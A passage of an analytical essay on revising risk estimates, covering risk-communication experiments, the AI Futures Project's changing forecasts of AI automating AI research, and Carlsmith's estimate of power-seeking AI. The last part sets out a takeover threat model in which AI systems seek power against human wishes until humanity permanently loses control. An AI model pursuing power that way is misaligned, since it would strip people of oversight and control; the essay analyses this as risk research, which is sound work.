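The direction of a revision can affect choices even when the current risk is the same. Medical Xpress' *New research uncovers why an increase in probability feels riskier* (2016) describes an experiment in which Maglio and Polman offered shoppers at a farmers' market a choice between two free bottles of wine. The cheaper bottle supposedly had no risk of being spoiled, and the more expensive one had a 15% risk. Shoppers were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. Vrablicz describes another of their studies, in which people were willing to pay more for an environmentally friendly product after reading that the estimated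 risk of permanent ocean damage had risen to 30% than after reading that it had fallen to 30%.

Lower trust doesn't reliably lead to less caution. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first study, changed forecasts made students expect a wider range of snowfall and close schools more readily, even though they trusted those forecasts less. People in Jenkins and colleagues' experiments trusted the expert less after the flood or fire, but became willing to pay more for insurance. The expert's use of words or numbers made no difference to evacuation decisions and had no consistent effect on what people would pay for insurance.

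Among Canadians who had not already installed a contact-tracing app, reading about changed health guidance lowered the average intention to download one from 3.16 to 2.41 on a five-point scale. Americans showed no such effect. Neither group became less willing to be vaccinated, but more than 80% already said they probably or definitely would be, which left little room to detect a general shift. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor guide to whether people will take precautions after a revision.

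### Warning people in advance

Gretton and colleagues then tested a remedy on 1,399 Americans. Half of them read a 98-word message before reading about the guidance. The message explained that better evidence can replace earlier findings, so authorities who consistently follow the best evidence will have to change their recommendations. It also asked readers to imagine being in the authorities' position.

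| Average rating | Consistent guidance | Changed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7), no warning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, with warning | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7), no warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, with warning | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1–5), no warning | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Intention to get vaccinated, with warning | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Changed guidance lowered all three ratings compared with consistent guidance, but only when participants did not receive the warning. These differences were small, about 0.28 standard deviations for expertise and 0.24 for trustworthiness. The result for vaccination became uncertain when the researchers controlled for participants' other characteristics.

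The warning also had a cost. It closed the gap in expertise partly by raising the rating for changed guidance, by 0.18 points, but mostly by lowering the rating for consistent guidance, by 0.29. An authority that warns of changes and then makes none may look less expert than if it had said nothing. If q is the chance that the guidance will change, the warning improves the average rating when

gain × q > loss × (1 − q).

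On average, the warning raises ratings of expertise only if q, the chance that the estimate will be revised, is above about 60%. For trustworthiness, the threshold is about 40%, because the warning added 0.28 points when the estimate was revised and took away 0.19 when it wasn't. These figures are rough, since only two of the four shifts were statistically significant. A risk model that its owners update every year will easily exceed both thresholds, but a one-off estimate that nobody plans to revisit may not.

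Researchers delivered the warning in this experiment. Gretton and colleagues caution that people might dismiss it as an excuse if the official who changed the advice also gave the warning, so they suggest using two different communicators. They tested only changes towards greater danger, so we don't know whether the warning helps when a risk turns out smaller than expected.

### From small revisions to large ones

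None of the probabilities in the scenarios above more than doubled, and nearly all lay between 10% and 80%. Estimates of rare risks can change by much larger factors, such as a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1%. Hohle and Teigen's participants most often expected the next revision to change the estimate by the same number of percentage points, which would give 1.9% in this case. Someone who expected another tenfold rise would predict 10%. The experiments don't show which prediction people would make after so large a revision, or whether they would abandon the source instead.

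Most of the volunteers were students or people recruited online, responding to invented situations within minutes of reading about them. In the volcano experiment, the second evacuation decision took place "two years later" only in the story. The snow and wine experiments offered real but small rewards. Outside the laboratory, people also hear critics explain why a figure changed, and may hear about the same revision for months. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of people's first reactions than to their strength or duration.

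### Publishing a revision

The evidence still supports a procedure, as long as its users know which parts have been tested:

| Step | Support from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Announce in advance that the estimate will change | Tested on health guidance: helps if a change follows, can backfire if none does |
| Give probabilities as numbers, with a range | Tested for unlikely events that then happened |
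| Publish a justified revision promptly | Indirect: inaccurate forecasts cost more trust than changed ones |
| Show the old and new figures side by side | Tested without an explanation: people expect the change to continue |
| Say which way the next revision could go | Reasonable but untested |
| Name the cause | Tested only as a general reference to better evidence |
| Say what did not change | Reasonable but untested |
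| Keep dated versions | Reasonable but untested |

Showing both the old and new figures can lead readers to imagine a trend. Maglio advises marketers describing a decline to mention only the latest estimate or to assure people that the trend means nothing. Publishers of risk estimates should not omit the old figure, because readers need it for a like-for-like comparison and a critic will supply it anyway. Assuring readers that the trend means nothing is better, provided it is true. A team whose revisions have kept moving in one direction should correct its forecasts before telling the public to ignore the pattern. If a temporary rise is likely, the publisher should say so, as ESA did for asteroid 2024 YR4.

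If a publisher doesn't explain why it revised an estimate, people may assume that the danger itself has changed. A general appeal to scientific progress won't correct that mistake. The publisher should name the causes, such as new data or a changed assumption, and say roughly how much each contributed.

Saying what stayed the same can keep readers from discarding sound findings along with a faulty number. The statement should be specific, because Gretton and colleagues warn that officials who stress their consistency may arouse suspicion. Dated versions of the estimates let outsiders check these claims and test the series for drift. They might also have prevented the newspapers' confusion over the dates in *AI 2027*.

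For the invented dam, with an invented range for the new estimate, a notice might read:

> We now put the chance of water overtopping the dam at 28 in 10,000 each year (probably between 10 and 75). Our last estimate was 10 in 10,000 (probably between 2 and 33). About a third of the increase comes from twenty more years of flood records. The rest comes from correcting our assumption that the two gates fail independently, since one power cut could jam both. The dam has not changed, and neither has our estimate for the most extreme floods. We will update these figures next year, and they could go up or down. All earlier versions remain on our website.

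The technical report behind the notice should add how far the records' share depends on the order of the two changes.

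## Revised forecasts of when AI will automate its own research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, does much of what a good revision notice requires by dating its forecasts, publishing ranges and giving reasons for changes. Outsiders can therefore follow its revisions, which have been large. In 2025 the group moved its dates for highly capable AI several years later. In 2026 it moved them earlier again, and on 10 November 2026 its forecasters wrote that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027.

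The forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, so better AI arrives sooner and helps more. A small change in the estimated strength of that loop can move the forecast date by years, so even careful forecasters will sometimes make large revisions.

### Four milestones

The group has used four main milestones:

- A superhuman coder outperforms the best programmers at an AI company.
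- An automated coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group considers this slightly easier than a superhuman coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's charts call this artificial general intelligence (AGI).

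The table shows forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two *AI 2027* authors whose forecasts go back furthest. All dates are their all-things-considered forecasts rather than raw model output.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028, mode 2027 | Unclear | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 | Unclear | – |
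| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 | Unclear | – |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2033 | Unclear | Corrected model; signs that AI tools slowed some programmers |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | Unclear | New model |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 | Unclear | New model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear | Faster progress in coding |
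| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median November 2027 | As fast as technically feasible | Two new ways to estimate the date |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible | Two new ways to estimate the date |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Report on progress at Anthropic |
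| November 2026 | All authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Report on progress at Anthropic |

Few of these rows can be compared directly, because the milestone changed from AGI to coding to research, and the assumption about a slowdown changed too. Until August 2026, the group's documents implied that its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown. This assumption can change a forecast substantially. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030, and 20 points of the other 50 come from a possible slowdown, then ruling out the slowdown raises the chance to 50 in 80, or about 63%, without any new information about the technology.

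The best comparisons use one forecaster and one milestone. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from mid-2028 in April 2026 to November 2027 in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group's dates as slightly earlier. That is fair for Lifland, but Kokotajlo's revision cut the time remaining, measured from August, from about 22 months to 15, or by about a third. The clearer condition may explain some of that change.

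### How newspapers compared the wrong figures

The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and other outlets reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The AI Futures Project found two mistakes in the coverage besides the mix-up of mode and median described earlier. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and some attributed the date on its website to Kokotajlo, although the site was showing results for Lifland's assumptions.

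Part of the problem came from a third statistic, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. This date can differ a lot from the median of many runs. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of mastering coding by 2030 and, independently, a 50% chance of mastering the choice of experiments by then. With both inputs set to their medians, the model gives 2030 as the date when AI has mastered both. But the chance that AI has mastered both by 2030 is only 25%, so the median date for mastering both is later.

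The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) pointing out that 2027 was only the mode, but by then the scenario had been out under that title for seven months.

### The April 2025 model and its critic

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* drew on a model with two variants. One extended a trend in time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to estimate when AI could handle tasks as long as a superhuman coder could. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The other variant estimated when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the gaps between such tests and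 real work. Both allowed for AI speeding up research in the meantime. The median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which attacked the equations, the code and the evidence for them. A central target was an assumption in many of the runs that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

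T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

With such a curve, the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. If AI needs 12 more doublings to become a superhuman coder, the formula gives 36 months. If today's AI had a time horizon a thousand times shorter, it would need 22 doublings, and the formula would give 45 months. That is only nine months later, compared with 50 months later if every doubling took equally long. The result therefore depends much more on the choice of curve than on METR's measurements. titotal argued that the forecast gave little evidence for that choice, and found places where the code did not match the published description.

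The group accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing those corrections and evidence that AI tools were making some programmers slower.

They continued to disagree about the accelerating curve. The argument for it is that an AI able to finish a month-long project may already have most of the skills needed for a year-long one, so later doublings should come more easily. This is plausible, and a constant doubling time is also an assumption, but the argument doesn't justify 10% rather than 2% or 20%. By August 2026 the group listed the acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, because people disagreed strongly about its size and their choices could lead to vastly different dates. titotal was right that the forecast was fragile, but this did not show whether the true date was earlier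 or later.

### The December 2025 model

The group stopped patching its first model and replaced it with the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. The new model is built around effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Companies raise effective compute by buying more chips or discovering better methods.

The model divides the discovery of better methods into three stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the coding, which lets a company run its experiments sooner. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the third, AI does the research itself, so each improvement in software produces a better researcher. Computing power limits the speed of progress throughout, because ideas still have to be tested in experiments. The model repeats the calculation many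 times with inputs drawn from each forecaster's ranges.

The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the April model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland's forecast moved less, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for the slightly easier automated coder. He had already set his 2025 forecast later than the model's to allow for its faults, so it already included much of the delay that the new model added. Similarly, an insurer may add a margin to allow for faults in a storm model, then remove it once the supplier corrects the model.

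### When the measurements changed too

The December model still used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and METR was revising them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of existing systems with a new set of tasks. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, rose from the 137 minutes METR first published to 214, although GPT-5 had not changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a correction that lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%.

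Corrections like these matter less than their size suggests. A 20% cut in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, the cut moves the forecast by less than six weeks. A change in the doubling rate matters far more because it affects every future doubling.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in April 2026. He did so because METR's revised trend was faster than its old one, new systems had kept up the pace, and the group had re-examined the older data. He had also thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce this to one-year tasks.

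Swapping the two changes in and out, as with the dam's flood records and gates, shows roughly what each contributed. Suppose that the 80% time horizon started at one hour, that a working year is 2,000 hours and that the doubling time stays constant. The months needed to reach the bar are then:

| | Bar at three years | Bar at one year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
| Doubling time of 4 months | 50 | 44 |

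The faster trend explains between 16 and 19 of the 25 months, and the lower bar explains the rest. The real model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's date moved by about 18 months, but the example shows how the two changes differ. New measurements can be used to check the trend, but nobody will know whether one year was the right bar until an automated coder exists.

One wrong input can make a forecast wrong even when its other inputs are accurate. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's older AI forecasts. Their estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real rate was 200%. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about one task.

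### The August 2026 forecast

In August the group added two other ways to estimate the date of an automated coder. One extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. The other, which it preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The months remaining are then

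5 × log₂(19 / (uplift today − 1)).

An uplift of 2 gives 21 months, or May 2028. But the evidence on today's uplift varied widely:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study of programmers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might stop them using it. The Anthropic staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them. So the forecast depended on how Kokotajlo weighed two sources that were probably biased in opposite directions.

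The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo pointed out that he had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would give. That removes one source of bias, but he still chose all the inputs, with the same general view of AI progress.

The group also compared actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the group's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both points can be true, but the research speed-up drives the feedback loop, so an average that gave it little weight was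 a poor test of the most important part of the forecast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main test of the August model came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They examined scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

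The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Several different figures for the acceleration are in circulation, two of them both 1.7:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgement of the acceleration |
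| 1.1–2.9 times | The index result under different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | The index result when other companies' models are included |
| 1.7 times | Total acceleration reported with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models |
| 1.7 times | AI Futures Project's estimate of the part due to AI |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the figure of 1.4 come from Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They show that the choice of analysis matters as much as the statistical error. A value of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed. METR's figure of 1.9 differs from the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

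METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It gave several reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, including that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen very recently and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

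Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even if that is a good reason to withhold them, the 80% on which the later forecasts rely is still a guess with no published basis.

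### From twice as fast to 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) derives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's findings. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

The same arithmetic shows how uncertain that figure is. Even if AI's share of the acceleration is exactly 80%, its part is 1.24 if the total is 1.3, and 2.6 if the total is 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's low case would fit that expectation.

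A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument starts from a doubling of overall progress. Effective compute grows through chips at some rate c and through software at a rate s. If chips keep growing at the same rate but the total doubles, software must grow m times as fast as before, where

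c + m × s = 2 × (c + s), so m = 2 + c/s.

If software used to contribute as much as chips, m is 3. If it contributed twice as much, m is 2.5.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress without more experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's result, Cotra puts the increase in effective labour at 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she thinks a roughly 10-fold increase may be needed by now.

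Anthropic staff reported an uplift of up to 12 times in informal polls, which is consistent with Cotra's range. But METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The agreement is also limited support for Cotra's estimate, since her range was wide and she considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

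### A result the model had nearly ruled out

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 at under 4%. On a normal distribution, a result with a 4% chance lies about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. That is a large error, but past forecasts have often been wrong by that much. The versions with Lifland's and Halstead's inputs did worse.

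The group responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
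| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods behind them share evidence. Nearly all rely on data from Anthropic, and several rely on METR's result or on reports from Anthropic's staff. If the 1.7 figure is too high, most of the dates will be too early. The three methods used in August also agreed with one another, but they did not predict the surprise in November.

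### Keeping only the runs that fit

The last row of the table comes from filtering the model's runs. The model draws thousands of sets of inputs and simulates a future for each. Lifland and colleagues left the inputs and equations unchanged and kept only the runs that showed an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date became later, because many of the first set of runs had shown faster growth than that.

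Three features of this case make the result doubtful, even though filtering is a standard way to update a model on new evidence and it would be strange to ignore METR's report.

One is that filtering assumes the model's equations are right and looks only for better inputs. A surprise should also lower confidence in the equations. Suppose someone had been 90% sure of the model's structure in August, and thought that if the structure was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. The model gave it 4%. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the structure falls to

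(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 55%.

The 90% and 30% are invented, but similar figures would also leave serious doubt about the model's structure. The forecasters looked for faults and tested changes to both inputs and equations. They described this work as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. Until they know, they can't tell whether the same fault affects the forecast from now to 2027.

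Filtering also relied on the part of the model that the forecasters had considered least, the runs with unusual combinations of inputs. If 4% of 10,000 runs reach 1.7, only 400 remain. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's by September 2026. Outsiders can partly check that. Halstead had noted in August that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched experts in preliminary tests, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. Anthropic staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, not by working fully autonomously. If AI's research taste was in fact lower, the remaining runs reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, and their dates for the next milestone have little value.

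The last problem is that 1.7 is not an exact measurement. A forecaster should combine this noisy result with the model's prediction, which gives a figure between the two. Suppose the August model's median was 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that 1.24 to 2.6 is a 90% range around 1.7. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4, or closer to 1.6 if the model's range should have been twice as wide. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 discards the model's estimate of the present but still relies on its forecast of the future. A forecaster who thinks the August inputs behind that estimate were bad can defend this, but has less reason to trust the other inputs from August.

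### Allowing for a model's faults

Lifland had faced a similar problem in 2025, when the model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028. He published a median of 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the model was confused, badly framed or incomplete. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's date. He again placed his forecast later than the model's, but by a smaller margin because the new model was better tested.

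His judgement in 2025 was sound given what he knew, and titotal's critique soon showed that the model had faults of the kind he had allowed for. But no superhuman coder had appeared by August 2026, so he was comparing an old forecast with newer ones rather than with an outcome. Three months later, he thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, which would make December 2028 look like a better forecast than 2030 for a superhuman coder.

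Shifting a forecast later protects only against a model that predicts progress too quickly. Unknown faults can also make a model predict progress too slowly, as the August model did if METR is right. Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder left much more room for late arrival than for early arrival, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070 and a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027. A better allowance for unknown faults would widen the range in both directions and move the median only if there was a specific reason to expect error in one direction.

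The model gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance of arrival by 2035, so his correction mostly moved the forecast later.

### Reactions since 10 November

*Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, agrees with the direction of the new forecast but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. It also faults forecasters for needing METR's report, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

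That complaint has some merit. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model in September, and a forecaster who took that seriously would have partly revised their forecast then. But forecasters were right to give METR's report more weight, because companies have a commercial interest in describing rapid progress, and a report by outsiders with access to internal data is better evidence than a company's own claim. The redactions reduce that advantage, because the public still has to take the findings largely on trust.

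Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who thought METR's report "is missing too much". It also reports a complaint about METR's independence, because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. Cotra, who found the report alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

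### Reading the series

Changes in the milestone make the November revision hard to measure, but a bound is possible. An AI that could replace a company's researchers should also be able to replace its programmers. The chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 should therefore have been no higher in August than the chance of an automated coder by then. Drawing straight lines between the percentiles published in August gives the middle column:

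| Forecaster | Automated coder by end of 2027, August forecast | Superhuman AI researcher by end of 2027, November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Just over 50% | More than 50% |
| Halstead | About 30% | More than 50% |
| Lifland | About 20% | More than 50% |

Lifland's estimate therefore rose from 20% or less to over 50% in three months. Kokotajlo's probably rose by less. He had estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, so his August figure for 2027 must have been below 50%.

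Over a longer period, both forecasters have repeatedly revised their medians in the same direction. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, then later twice, to 2033 and then 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2027 at the start of 2025 and December 2030 a year later. Such runs could mean that both reacted too slowly to news. But a median can drift later because the event hasn't happened yet, and Lifland reconstructed several of the older dates from partial statements. They also share evidence and a model, so their series are not independent, and there is too little data to rule out that their forecasting was sound.

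In April 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2028. He then pushed the date out by nearly three years, but by November 2026 he and his colleagues gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. After four models or major changes of method, his dates are close to where they began. He may have responded soundly to evidence that pointed one way and then the other, or his dates may follow the most recent evidence too closely. Each reversal makes the second explanation more likely.

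The weaker claim that nobody can safely rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is the best supported. The August forecasts put a substantial chance on an automated coder by then, METR's report raised that chance, and even thezvi's more cautious reading puts the chance of a researcher not far below 50%. The series doesn't support a particular month, and February 2027 is its least reliable date because it comes from a small selection of runs of a model whose predictions had just been wrong.

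The modelling has become more useful in one respect. The group published a probability for the speed-up in November 2026, a prediction that could be proved wrong within months, and said so when it failed. A model of a feedback loop can also show which measurements matter most, such as AI's research taste and its share of the speed-up. It makes sense to keep the method for those purposes, but to stop quoting its median as a date until the group can explain why the prediction failed.

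McCandlish promised that Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress would come within weeks, and it could support or undermine the 80%. In half of the filtered runs, a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of February 2027, and AI speeds up progress far more than it does now. If the measured speed-up is still near 1.7 next spring, most of those runs will have been wrong, and filtering again to keep the few that fit would be much harder to defend.

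## How much weight to give a revised estimate of harm from AI

The AI Futures Project found out within three months that its model had nearly ruled out the speed-up METR reported. Estimates of harm can rarely be tested so quickly, and for human extinction there can be no record to test them against. If one analyst puts the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%, it would take almost 250 years without such an epidemic for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

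Experts supply most of the inputs to estimates of harm from AI from judgement, and they disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Many harm estimates also assume a certain level of AI capability, so they can go out of date when AI improves, even if the risk model hasn't changed.

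### Six premises multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070 and destroy most of the value of its future. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
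| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands strategy and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
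| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%.

Multiplying several probabilities magnifies small changes. If the first five figures rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, none moves by more than 12 percentage points, but the product doubles to 10.4%. The effect is greatest when the errors are all in the same direction, as they probably will be for someone who is generally too relaxed about AI. If each of the first five figures should be 20% higher (78% instead of 65%, for example), the product is too low by a factor of 2.5. If errors of that size are independent, the typical combined error is only a factor of 1.5.

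Readers already had good reason not to rely on Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, because he had told them his numbers were unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A figure a little above 10% is well inside the wider range and just outside the narrower one, so the revision alone is no reason to trust the report less.

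He revised his estimate because two of his own figures conflicted, not because of new data, as he explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had given powerful AI a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so his 5% estimate of the total risk implied about a 92% chance that humanity would be fine if such AI did exist. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that when he encountered it. The revision therefore corrected a mistake, but the evidence of the mistake was another judgement. He concedes that fear can mislead people when the thing they fear is close, as it does for people with a phobia of flying, but he trusts his future self more because he will have seen more by then.

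His explanation suggests a check on any conditional estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives the next AI model an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her total is 18%. But if she would say 50% after seeing such a model, her total today should be 42%. She can test the 20% figure by imagining that the model has already turned out to be frighteningly capable and asking whether 20% still seems right.

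The list of premises may also have pushed the total down. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticizes the report for asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith had tried a version with three premises and another worded in terms of things going well. Both gave the same answer, but he admitted that he was used to that answer by then. He also noted that catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for them.

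AI progress since then mainly affects the first premise, because forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project now put powerful AI decades before 2070. Raising its probability from 65% to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of 7.5%. The other premises concern how hard it is to build safe systems and how people will respond to dangerous ones, and benchmark scores can't settle either question.

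### When the method of averaging matters more than the evidence

The 2026 blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* raises its author's P(doom), slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, from 3.38% a year earlier to 17.42%. Both estimates take an "inside view", which the author gets by working through eleven claims about AI, and adjust it for what other people think. The inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, but the adjustment changed much more. The old adjustment cut the estimate more than tenfold. The new one is a weighted average that gives 40% of the weight to the inside view and 60% to the median estimate of a group of superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), which was 0.88%.

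Swapping the evidence and the method separates their effects. If the old adjustment multiplied the odds, the four combinations are:

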